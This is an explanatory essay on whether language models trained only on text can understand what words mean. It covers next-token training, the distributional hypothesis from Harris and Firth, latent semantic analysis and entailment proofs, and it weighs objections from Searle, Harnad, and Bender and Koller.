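# Can a Model Trained Only to Predict Text Understand What Words Mean?

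## What would count as understanding a word?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a piece of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. In the first stage of training, the program goes through a vast quantity of writing and estimates what comes next at each point. If it trains on text alone, it never sees, holds or tastes the things the text is about. It still learns to write fluently, and for the most part correctly, about lemons. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether it then understands the word "lemon".

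Some of that disagreement is over evidence and some is over the word "understand". In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that researchers hold different and often unstated assumptions about meaning, and that these assumptions determine which evidence each of them counts as relevant. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment without either misreading the data.

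### How a language model learns

A model works with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Lemon" might be one token and "lemony" two. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" draw on the vector for "class". So "lemon" ends up with one vector in a recipe and a different one in a complaint about a second-hand car. These vectors represent the word in context, and most experiments on models' knowledge of words examine them.

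From the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high one. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Over a whole text $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the penalties add up to the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

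Suppose the text reads "the lemon tasted sour". A model that gave "sour" a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, while one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The text is the only source of correction, and nobody labels sentences as true or defines a lemon.

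This is next-token prediction, and it produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Developers therefore add post-training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The model first trains on examples of instructions with good responses. In the next step, preference tuning, a second model, the reward model, learns to approximate human judgements of answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can supply the reward, for instance +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

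The training objective explains how a base model's weights got their values, which is a different question from what the trained network computes with them. Answering the second question requires examining the network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a base model cannot have learned anything about lemons because it only predicts tokens.

### Why the test needs text-only base models

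Most leading models of 2026 are poor subjects for such a test. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the model was first trained on images, audio and video as well as text and code, and its post-training used instructions, rewards and human preferences. Google (2026) describes Gemini's training data the same way in a more recent summary. If Gemini groups lemons with limes, it might have learned to do so from sentences or from photographs. After preference tuning, a model might also describe lemons as people do because human raters preferred the descriptions that sounded right to them.

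So the clean test uses a text-only model, preferably a base model. It also helps to know exactly what text the model was trained on, which commercial developers rarely disclose. Van Duijn and colleagues name BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as models whose makers have published everything, training data included. A "large language model" may not be text-only, since many writers, including van Duijn and colleagues, now use the term for systems that also process images.

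Testing text-only base models has two drawbacks. The first is that they are awkward to question, and a bad answer from one is weak evidence of ignorance. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that base models seem unable to judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, yet the probabilities they assign to words do separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, researchers give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it rates "are" above "is" as the next word. Asking the model directly would miss this ability. The second drawback is that text-only base models are often smaller or older than the best current systems, so where one fails, a larger one with the same kind of training might not.

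### Four things "lemon" could involve

A lemon is a citrus fruit, more like a lime than a banana, sourer than an orange, and something people squeeze over fish. Facts like these relate the word to other words, and the whole pattern of similarities and differences is its relational structure. This structure includes much of what people would accept as knowing the word, including the inferences that philosophers call its conceptual role, such as that someone who bit into a lemon probably winced. But the pattern alone does not settle which thing each word refers to. If you had a complete table of similarities among ten thousand items with all the names removed, you could study it at length and still not be sure which row was the lemon.

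Reference is the relation between the word "lemon" and the fruit. A speaker can refer to lemons while knowing little about them. A child who believes that lemons are unripe oranges is wrong about *lemons*, which is only possible if the child's word already refers to them. Philosophers of language disagree about whether a model's words can inherit this relation from the people who wrote its training text.

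Sensory content is the part of the concept "lemon" that comes from seeing the yellow skin, smelling it when you scratch it, and tasting the fruit. It comes in degrees; a person born without a sense of smell has less of it for "lemon" than a cook does. It is easy to confuse with relational structure, because text is full of sensory vocabulary. A text-only model can learn that lemons are yellow, that yellow is closer to orange than to blue, and that people pull a face at sour things, but these are all relations between words. An experiment on sensory content has to test for something that such relations leave out.

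Correct use is the easiest of the four to observe. It means putting the word into sensible sentences, applying it to new cases and following other people's use of it, including figurative uses such as calling a bad car a lemon. Post-trained models do very well by this standard. In an experiment in *Large language models have learned to use language*, participants' ratings showed no detectable difference in meaningfulness between sentences from GPT-5 and sentences from other people. But van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mancoridis and colleagues in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then misapplied it in ways that no person who could give the definition would.

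People can have some of these without the others. A toddler may recognise lemons and hate the taste while knowing almost nothing about citrus. Someone who has only read about yuzu can refer to the fruit and say sensible things about it without knowing how it smells.

Felt experience, such as what sourness is like for the person tasting it, is different from all four kinds of understanding. An electronic nose can tell lemon oil from orange oil by their chemistry, but most people would hesitate to say that it smells anything in the way they do. Similarly, a model could have all four kinds of understanding, and that would not settle whether it has felt experience.

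"Grounded" and "human-like" are different standards too. A word is grounded if it is linked to what it is about, and not only to other words. The oldest objection in this debate is that text can never supply such a link. A system is human-like to the extent that it organises and uses concepts as people do. If the token "lemon" were connected to the electronic nose, it would be grounded in a thin way, even if the system grouped lemons with furniture polish. A text-only model might sort fruit exactly as people do and still have no link to any fruit. Most experiments on text-only models test for resemblance to people, so showing that a model's words are grounded takes a further argument.

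### What researchers have said when asked

The best-known poll on the question, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), deliberately left "understand" undefined. It surveyed people working in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. One statement was that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. When the statement also allowed the model images or other sensory data, 67% agreed.

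The statement's wording makes it more surprising that nearly half of respondents did not agree. It claims only that *some* model *could* understand in some non-trivial sense. Anyone who thought that text can teach relational structure, and that relational structure is a kind of understanding, should have agreed.

The figure also depends on who answered. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional association. In a more representative sample, fewer than half might well have agreed, though much would depend on researchers in Asia, who were 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

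More recent polls have asked different questions. In a survey reported in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), 11% of philosophers said that language models *know* things and 54% said they don't, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% no. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete responses from 303 researchers in several fields, 29% of whom regarded current systems as intelligent. Neither result is specific to models trained only on text. Van Duijn and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2022 poll for current opinion, but it is best read as a record of opinion at the time.

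### Comparing a model with a person

A model's vector for "lemon" may contain several thousand numbers, and none of them corresponds to anything in a person's head, so the two can't be compared number by number. In representational similarity analysis, the researcher instead measures how far apart each pair of items is for the model and for the person, then checks whether pairs that are farther apart for one tend to be farther apart for the other.

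The example below shows the method with three words and invented distances. For the two networks, the distances measure how far apart the vectors point, starting at 0 for the same direction. For people, they are dissimilarity ratings from 1 to 7.

| Pair | Text-only model | People | Image-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon–lime | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| lemon–canary | 0.7 | 5 | 0.3 |
| lime–canary | 0.8 | 6 | 0.6 |

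The scales differ, so the usual practice is to compare ranks. From closest pair to furthest, the text-only model's order is 1, 2, 3 and so is people's. The rank correlation between them is 1, a perfect match. The image-trained network, which in this example goes mainly by colour, puts the lemon nearer to the canary than to the lime, and its ranks down the table are 2, 1, 3. The formula for the rank correlation is

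$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference in rank for each pair and $n$ the number of pairs. Here the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

Three pairs can be ordered in six ways, so a system with nothing in common with people would match people's order by chance one time in six. Real studies use far more pairs; a hundred words yield 4,950. To check that a score is not luck, researchers typically shuffle the word labels many times and count how often the shuffled data score at least as high.

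The method uses only distances, so it measures only relational structure. A perfect score is possible even if the words refer to nothing. For example, replacing "lemon", "lime" and "canary" with nonsense syllables in one of the systems would not change the score.

Researchers use encoding models to compare language models with the brain. They record volunteers' brain activity with a scanner or electrodes while the volunteers read or listen to a text, and they run the same text through a language model and collect its vectors. They then fit a regression that predicts the activity at each recording site from the vectors, and test it on text left out of the fitting. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured activity. Because the regression can give any weight to each number in the vectors, a good score shows that the vectors contain something that varies with the brain's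 response, but this need not be meaning.

Even a perfect model would not score 1, because brain recordings are noisy and people disagree with one another. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Researchers might estimate it by playing the same story to the same person twice and measuring how well one recording predicts the other, or, for ratings, by measuring how closely one group of people agrees with another. If the ceiling is 0.4, a correlation of 0.3 is three quarters of the attainable score. Many papers report only this fraction, which will be too high if the ceiling estimate is too low, so it helps to look for both the correlation and the ceiling.

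## Why would predicting the next word teach anything about meaning?

Most readers asked to fill in the blank in "squeeze a ___ over the fish" will offer "lemon" or "lime". People choose words for what they mean, so a word's meaning affects which sentences it appears in, and someone who had only the sentences could try to infer the word's meaning from them. This relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Arguments that a model can learn meaning by predicting text start from this hypothesis.

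### Harris, Firth and the company of words

The American linguist Zellig Harris gave the hypothesis its classic statement in *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954). He compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" fit into nearly all the same sentences, apart from a few that contain both, such as a remark that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of these contexts, but people seldom write that a lawyer examined their eyes. Harris proposed to measure the overlap by counting contexts, or by having speakers fill the gap in a sentence with any word they liked, without asking them what a word means. He concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", though he did not think that a word's contexts fully define its meaning. He also noted that his colleague Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested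 the oculist example, doubted that anyone could establish such a correlation.

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957), in a line that textbooks quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" His example was "ass", which in the English of his day usually followed "you silly" or "don't be such an". Similarly, "cows" occurs with "milk" and "tigresses" does not, which distinguishes the two words. But Firth warned against treating the words around a word as its whole meaning. He held that a text belongs to a situation, which includes the people present, the objects around them and what they do.

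Computer scientists usually cite Harris and Firth together. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) argue in *What company do words keep?* that this merges two different theories, since Harris kept to linguistic form and Firth refused to separate words from the situation in which they are used. A text-only model gets Harris's kind of context, but it gets Firth's only where a writer has described the situation.

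### A program takes a vocabulary test

Two psychologists, Landauer and Dumais (1997), ran the first large test of the hypothesis in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*. They estimated that an American seventh-grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly by reading. But studies of children's reading suggested a gain of about one word for every 20 paragraphs, and a seventh-grader reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day, which accounts for fewer than three words. They proposed that children learn the rest through indirect inference, with each passage slightly improving their knowledge of many words that are not in it.

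They built a program, latent semantic analysis, to see whether this could work. It started from a table with a row for every word and a column for every passage of an encyclopedia. Each cell held the number of times the word occurred in the passage. The program replaced the counts with their logarithms, so that the tenth occurrence of a word added less than the second occurrence, and gave less weight to words spread evenly over all passages, such as "the". It then compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, until about 300 numbers represented each word.

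The compression makes indirect inference possible. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom appear in the same passage, but both appear with "cars". With only 300 numbers per word, the program cannot store every co-occurrence separately, and the closest approximation to the full table places "gears" near "brakes". "Semantic" and "carburetor" share no such neighbour, so they remain far apart. Landauer and Dumais compare this to estimating the distances between three houses. If the estimates are 5, 5 and 8, and you then learn that the houses stand on one straight road, you can correct them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9, because the two short distances must add up to the long one. Using fewer dimensions improves all the estimates at once, provided the number of dimensions is right.

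The test was 80 items from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. In each, the test-taker chooses which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word. The program chose the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. It got 64.4% right, while guessing would give 25%. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. The program also improved about as much per paragraph of text as schoolchildren do, and most of its gains came from indirect inference.

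Landauer and Dumais offered two readings of this result. The cautious one is that usage statistics contain much of the information needed for a vocabulary test, and the radical one is that human knowledge in general grows by a similar mechanism. The experiment supports the cautious reading. A synonym test measures only how words relate to one another, and the program ignored word order, so it treated "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same data.

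### Why one vector for "bat" is not enough

Latent semantic analysis was already a form of prediction, since its compression optimises, in a precise mathematical sense, the prediction of a passage's words from one another. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, made the prediction explicit. In one version, a very small neural network takes a word $w$ and estimates how likely each word $c$ in the vocabulary is to occur within a few places of it:

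$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}$$

Here $v_w$ is the vector for $w$, and $u_c$ is a second vector that represents $c$ as a neighbour of other words. The product $u_c \cdot v_w$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. Whenever "squeeze" occurs near "lemon" in the text, training moves the vector for "lemon" a little towards the neighbour-vector for "squeeze". "Lime" has similar neighbours, so its vector moves in similar directions, and the vectors for "lemon" and "lime" end up close together even though training never compares them directly. The entry on distributional semantics in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows a map of this kind, with mayonnaise near ketchup and mustard and farther from jam.

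But each word has a single vector, whatever sentence it is in. Training moves the vector for "bat" towards "cave" and "wings" in some passages and towards "pitcher" and "swing" in others. If the animal contexts alone would produce the vector (1, 0) and the sporting contexts (0, 1), an even mixture would produce a vector near (0.5, 0.5), equally similar to "moth" and "racket". People hardly ever use the word with that blended meaning. Adding another word's vector helps somewhat. In the encyclopedia's example, adding "ran" to "mouse" brings out the animal, and adding "broke" brings out the computer device.

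Language models avoid the problem by computing a word's vector from its context, and training them to predict the next word encourages this. "The bat flew back into the" and "She swung the bat and hit the" are likely to continue differently, so a model that treated "bat" identically in both would predict both badly.

### What knowing that stone is hard is worth

The training loss allows a calculation of how much a model gains from tracking a particular fact. Averaged over every occurrence of a context, the penalty that a model pays for the next word is the cross-entropy:

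$$H(p,q) = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 q(w) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

In this formula, $p(w)$ is how often the word $w$ follows the context, and $q(w)$ is the model's probability for it. $H(p)$ is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from the model's errors. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits.

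Suppose the next word after "the glass fell on stone and" is "broke" 90% of the time and "bounced" 10% of the time. After "the glass fell on a pillow and", the percentages are reversed, and the two contexts are equally common. A model that ignores the surface can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, because each follows half the time overall. Its loss is then $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit on every prediction.

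A model that does take account of the surface gives "broke" a probability of 0.9 after "stone". When "broke" comes, the loss is 0.15 bits, and in the one case in ten when "bounced" comes, it is 3.32 bits. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47$$

The figure is the same for the pillow sentences, with the words swapped. Taking the surface into account therefore reduces the loss by about 0.53 bits per prediction, so training favours weights that make the predictions depend on the surface.

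So far the model needs only a two-line table, "stone: broke, pillow: bounced", which hardly represents hardness. Representing hardness becomes useful when there are many cases to predict. Glasses also fall on marble, carpet, concrete and snow, and the hardness of a surface also affects whether knees bruise, footsteps echo and tent pegs go in. For 1,000 surfaces and 100 kinds of event, a table would need 100,000 entries, most of them for combinations that appear rarely or never in the training text. A model that stored one number for the hardness of each surface, and one for how much each kind of event depends on hardness, would need only 1,100. It could also make a sensible prediction about a jar falling on terrazzo without having seen that combination. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word but have limited capacity to do so. That limit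 favours the compact solution, much as the limit of 300 numbers did in latent semantic analysis.

If a character drops a glass in a hospital corridor, a good prediction of what comes next depends on what hospital floors are like, even if the text never mentions the floor and nobody has labeled it as hard. Experiments on trained models have found internal states that track unstated facts of this general kind.

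The saving in the example is called the mutual information between the surface and the next word. It is the uncertainty about the word before one knows the surface minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, here 1 − 0.47. Likewise, the most a model can save by tracking any other fact is the information that fact carries about the coming text, beyond what the model can already get from the words so far. If a fact makes no difference to anything people write, tracking it saves nothing, and a model will not learn it from prediction.

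### A proof about cats

Much of understanding language is knowing how whole sentences relate to each other. The most studied of these relations is entailment. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" because there is no possible situation in which the first sentence is true and the second is false. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) that, under certain assumptions about writers, the probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which others.

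In their simplest example, a writer knows how many cats John has and picks at random among the true things there are to write. The options are "John has a cat", "John has two cats" and stopping, which is always allowed. John has no cats, one cat or two cats, each with probability 1/3. The writer therefore has one option if John has no cats, two if he has one and three if he has two.

Take the text "John has two cats. John has a cat." It can only arise if John has two cats, so its probability is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The text "John has two cats. John has two cats." has exactly the same probability. Starting from the weaker sentence gives a different result. "John has a cat. John has two cats." again has probability 1/27, or about 0.04, but "John has a cat. John has a cat." can arise with one cat or with two, so its probability is

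$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{13}{108} \approx 0.12$$

In general, for such writers, a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when $y$ is as likely to follow $x$ as $x$ is to follow itself. Someone who knew how often each text occurs, but not what a cat is, could work out which of two sentences entails the other.

Real writers do not pick true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative speakers try to be informative without wasting words, and the main theorem concerns writers of this sort, whom Merrill and colleagues call Gricean. The probability that such a writer produces a sentence rises with the new information it gives the reader and falls with its cost, for example its length. For Gricean writers, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

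$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the writer stops there. The left side is the probability of going on to $y$ after $x$, relative to stopping. The right side is the same quantity for repeating $y$ straight after $y$. A repetition gives the reader no new information, so the right side depends only on how costly $y$ is to say. If the left side is equally low, then $y$ gave the reader nothing new after $x$ either, which means that $x$ already implied it. On this account "I have two cats. I have a cat." is a rare text because its second half is redundant, while "I have two cats. One is orange." is an ordinary one.

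The proof needs strong assumptions: writers believe what they write, readers take in everything at the first reading, and the language model has learned the probabilities of all texts perfectly. According to a later correction, pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also satisfy the equation. Merrill and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if differences in meaning always affect the probability of some text, then the probabilities determine the semantic relations whatever the writers are like. That theorem gives no method for extracting the relations, and there may be no practical one.

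Perfect learning is also a long way off. Applying the test to four-word sentences by counting would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require some ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had. A language model might do better by generalising, but Merrill and colleagues suspected that it would not do well enough. The test relies on the probability of the text $yy$, and almost nobody writes the same sentence twice in a row, so a model that got this probability badly wrong would be penalised very little in training. In a miniature language with three possible worlds, seven utterances and simulated Gricean writers, a simple model trained on up to ten million texts distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. It was unclear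 whether the same would hold for English.

### The test runs backwards on real text

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the answer for English was partly yes. For *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, they collected the probabilities that language models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, gave to pairs of sentences. The pairs came from four large collections written by crowd workers and from small sets that the researchers generated from templates. For each pair, they computed the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right. According to the theorem, the result should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for the rest.

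The test separated entailed pairs from non-entailed ones, though far from perfectly, and in the opposite direction from the one predicted. On all four large collections, entailed pairs tended to have higher scores. In real text, as the models had learned it, an entailed continuation was more likely than a non-entailed one.

With the sign reversed, the test beat both chance and a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on the reversed test. Pythia is a text-only base model whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Its score rose as training went on, with a sharp increase on three of the collections at around a billion tokens. This fits the idea that models gain some sensitivity to entailment as they learn to predict text.

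A less interesting explanation is that an entailed sentence often repeats words from the sentence before it and stays on the same topic, so any decent model will give such a sentence a high probability. Controlling for length does not rule this out. The template sentences are better evidence, because their right and wrong continuations use nearly the same words. After "Olivia saw Mia", for instance, the test compares "Mia was seen", which follows, with "Olivia was seen", which does not. The reversed test worked on these passives and on sentences with "all" and "some". But sentences with "and" and "or" went in the direction that the theorem predicts, and sentences with numbers mostly did too, so no single rule covered all the cases.

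Merrill and colleagues suspected that the problem was the assumption that writers avoid redundancy, so they searched for redundant sentences in books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and online answers. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. They estimated that if writers always avoided redundancy, the figure would be at most about 0.005%. Of the examples they sorted by hand, 44% were repetitions, as when a customer who had found a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, as when a reviewer described watery, salty oysters at length and then said they were disappointing.

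One possible reason for redundancy is that writers repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. If that were the only reason, repeating the first sentence several times inside the test should have restored the original direction, but it did not. Although the repetition improved the reversed test, inserting blank spaces instead produced most of the same gain, so the extra tokens probably just gave the models more computation.

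Merrill and colleagues prefer the account that writers build up to conclusions. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so stating the conclusion takes the writer less effort. If this reduction in effort is large enough, entailed sentences become more likely after their premises, and the test reverses. The account might also cover the exceptions. "I saw James" does not prepare a reader for "I saw James or Olivia", since Olivia has not come up. The direct evidence for the account is weak. Adding irrelevant statements to the premise lowered the scores in the largest models, as the account predicts, but the results for smaller models were inconsistent. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal.

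The 2024 experiment is therefore evidence against the specific mechanism in the 2022 proof, at least as a description of how people write. But it gives some support to the broader claim behind the proof, that the order of sentences partly reflects what they mean and that models pick up some of this information.

### Cheaper ways to a good prediction

The glass example shows that representing hardness would help a model to predict text. Whether a particular network learns to represent it depends on what else would lower the loss, and some alternatives are easier to learn. For example, a model could learn that a verb agrees with its subject, or it could learn that a verb agrees with the nearest noun, which is simpler and usually gives the right answer. Training favors the correct rule only on sentences where the two rules give different verb forms, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the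 table".

Models sometimes learn the better rule even when a shortcut fits the training text equally well. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models were trained only on text where subject and verb stood side by side, so both rules fitted perfectly. The models still chose the correct verb when many words came between. In other cases, language models seem to have learned the shortcut. They pass a test and then fail when someone rewords the questions, which suggests that they relied on surface patterns that happened to go with the right answers.

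The loss also counts every prediction equally. Much of what makes a word predictable is spelling, grammar, style and set phrases, and a fact that matters once in ten million words contributes almost nothing to the average. A model probably learns about hardness because it matters in so many sentences, but it might not learn about a rarer property, even one central to the meaning of some word. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a low loss what a model has learned. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, point out that the known scaling laws predict how the loss falls as models and their training data grow, but are much less useful for predicting how well the models will do on tests of reasoning. Next-token prediction also appears to be an inefficient way to learn the representations that image-trained networks form.

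Even if a network has an internal state that varies with the hardness of surfaces, people can dispute what the state represents. Millière and Buckner observe that next-token prediction rewards a state for helping to predict words. This makes it doubtful, at first sight, that training gives the state the function of tracking anything outside the text. On this view, the state might represent how people write about stone rather than how hard stone is.

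### "It only predicts the next word"

A common objection to everything above is that language models only predict the next word, so they cannot represent hardness or meaning. This is the redescription fallacy, and Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in it. It overlooks post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Only the second criticism applies to a text-only base model, but it is enough to answer the objection. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants, but describing the heart only in those terms would leave out that it pumps blood.

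Predicting the next word can require arithmetic. The text "417 × 38 =" has one correct continuation. If a network reliably completes problems like this that were not in its training data, it must somehow be doing the arithmetic, even though it is still predicting the next word. Gomes and Shyam argue similarly that next-token prediction is how a model acquires language and implies nothing about what the model can do afterwards.

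The same mistake can lead to the opposite conclusion. Someone might argue that a model must know about hardness because it predicts well and good prediction requires that knowledge. They would also be inferring what a network has learned from what it was trained to do, but the model may have found another way to predict well.

Some conclusions about a model can still follow from its training alone. Millière and Buckner accept that the data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn. An argument that text lacks something essential to meaning appeals to such a limit, so pointing out the redescription fallacy does not answer it.

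## Why might text alone never give words their meaning?

Arguments that a program can handle words well without understanding them are older than language models. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although this isn't in the story, because the programmers had supplied general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

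### Following rules for Chinese

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined doing a program's work by hand, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shape. He follows the rules to choose which characters to pass out when certain others come in. The people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions and the characters he passes out as answers, but he does not know this. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

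Many people answer that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. This last step is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. The memorised system might understand Chinese even though the man, asked in English, would truthfully deny knowing any. Searle replied that such a system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but that is what the two sides disagree about.

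Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man more characters, and that he could move the robot's legs by passing characters out without knowing it. In reply to a proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's neurons, he imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that stood in for the neurons, still without understanding Chinese. By the same reasoning, it would not matter that a language model is a neural network with no rule book, since the man could do its arithmetic by hand, given enough time, without understanding the words.

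Searle held that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, or of something with equivalent powers. If he is right, photographs and robot bodies would not help a computer understand words either. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that an image-trained model understands more than a text-only one.

### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic computer program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of unfamiliar characters leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought the task was impossible for this learner, but difficult and perhaps possible for someone who already speaks a language. Scholars have deciphered dead languages in roughly this way, relying on their first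 language and their experience of the world. People can interpret the program's symbols, but then the meaning comes from the people. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself.

Harnad's solution was to connect a basic vocabulary to perception. A system would first form what he called iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses. These let it judge how alike two horses are, but not decide which animals are horses, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. To identify horses, it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things it might confuse them with. The word "horse" is then a name for whatever has those features. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features from examples, with feedback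 on the correct name.

Once some words have this kind of connection, language can supply others. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, describing a zebra as a horse with stripes grounds "zebra" too, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the question of how many words need direct grounding as a problem about networks of definitions. Suppose a small dictionary defines "big" as "large", "large" as "big" and "huge" as "very big". A reader who already knows "big" and "very" can learn the other two words, but one who knows neither "big" nor "large" can't learn either from the dictionary, because their definitions form a loop. In general, definitions can supply the rest of a dictionary only if the reader already knows at least one word in every loop.

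On Harnad's view, text can teach a great deal if the learner starts with something other than text. This might be how schoolchildren learn most of the words they pick up from reading. A text-only model has no such start. Its vectors differ from the arbitrary symbols Harnad had in mind, since similar words have similar vectors. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that relations among vectors need a connection to the world as much as relations among symbols do.

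In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says he is surprised by how well ChatGPT performs, but he still holds that it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, meaning a connection from its words to their referents through perception and action. He conjectures that helpful regularities in language that appear only at very large scale make up for some of this lack. He calls these suggestions hunches. If they are right, a language model's good performance is weak evidence that its words are grounded.

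### Bender and Koller's argument

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the objection specifically about language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent about a window, which is not a piece of language. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Their argument can be set out as follows:

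1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contain only form.
3. Data that contain only form do not carry enough information to learn its relation to something else.
4. Therefore a model that learns only from such data cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use a story to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a coherent and friendly reply is usually enough. When A sends instructions for building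 a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has nothing useful to offer. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!"

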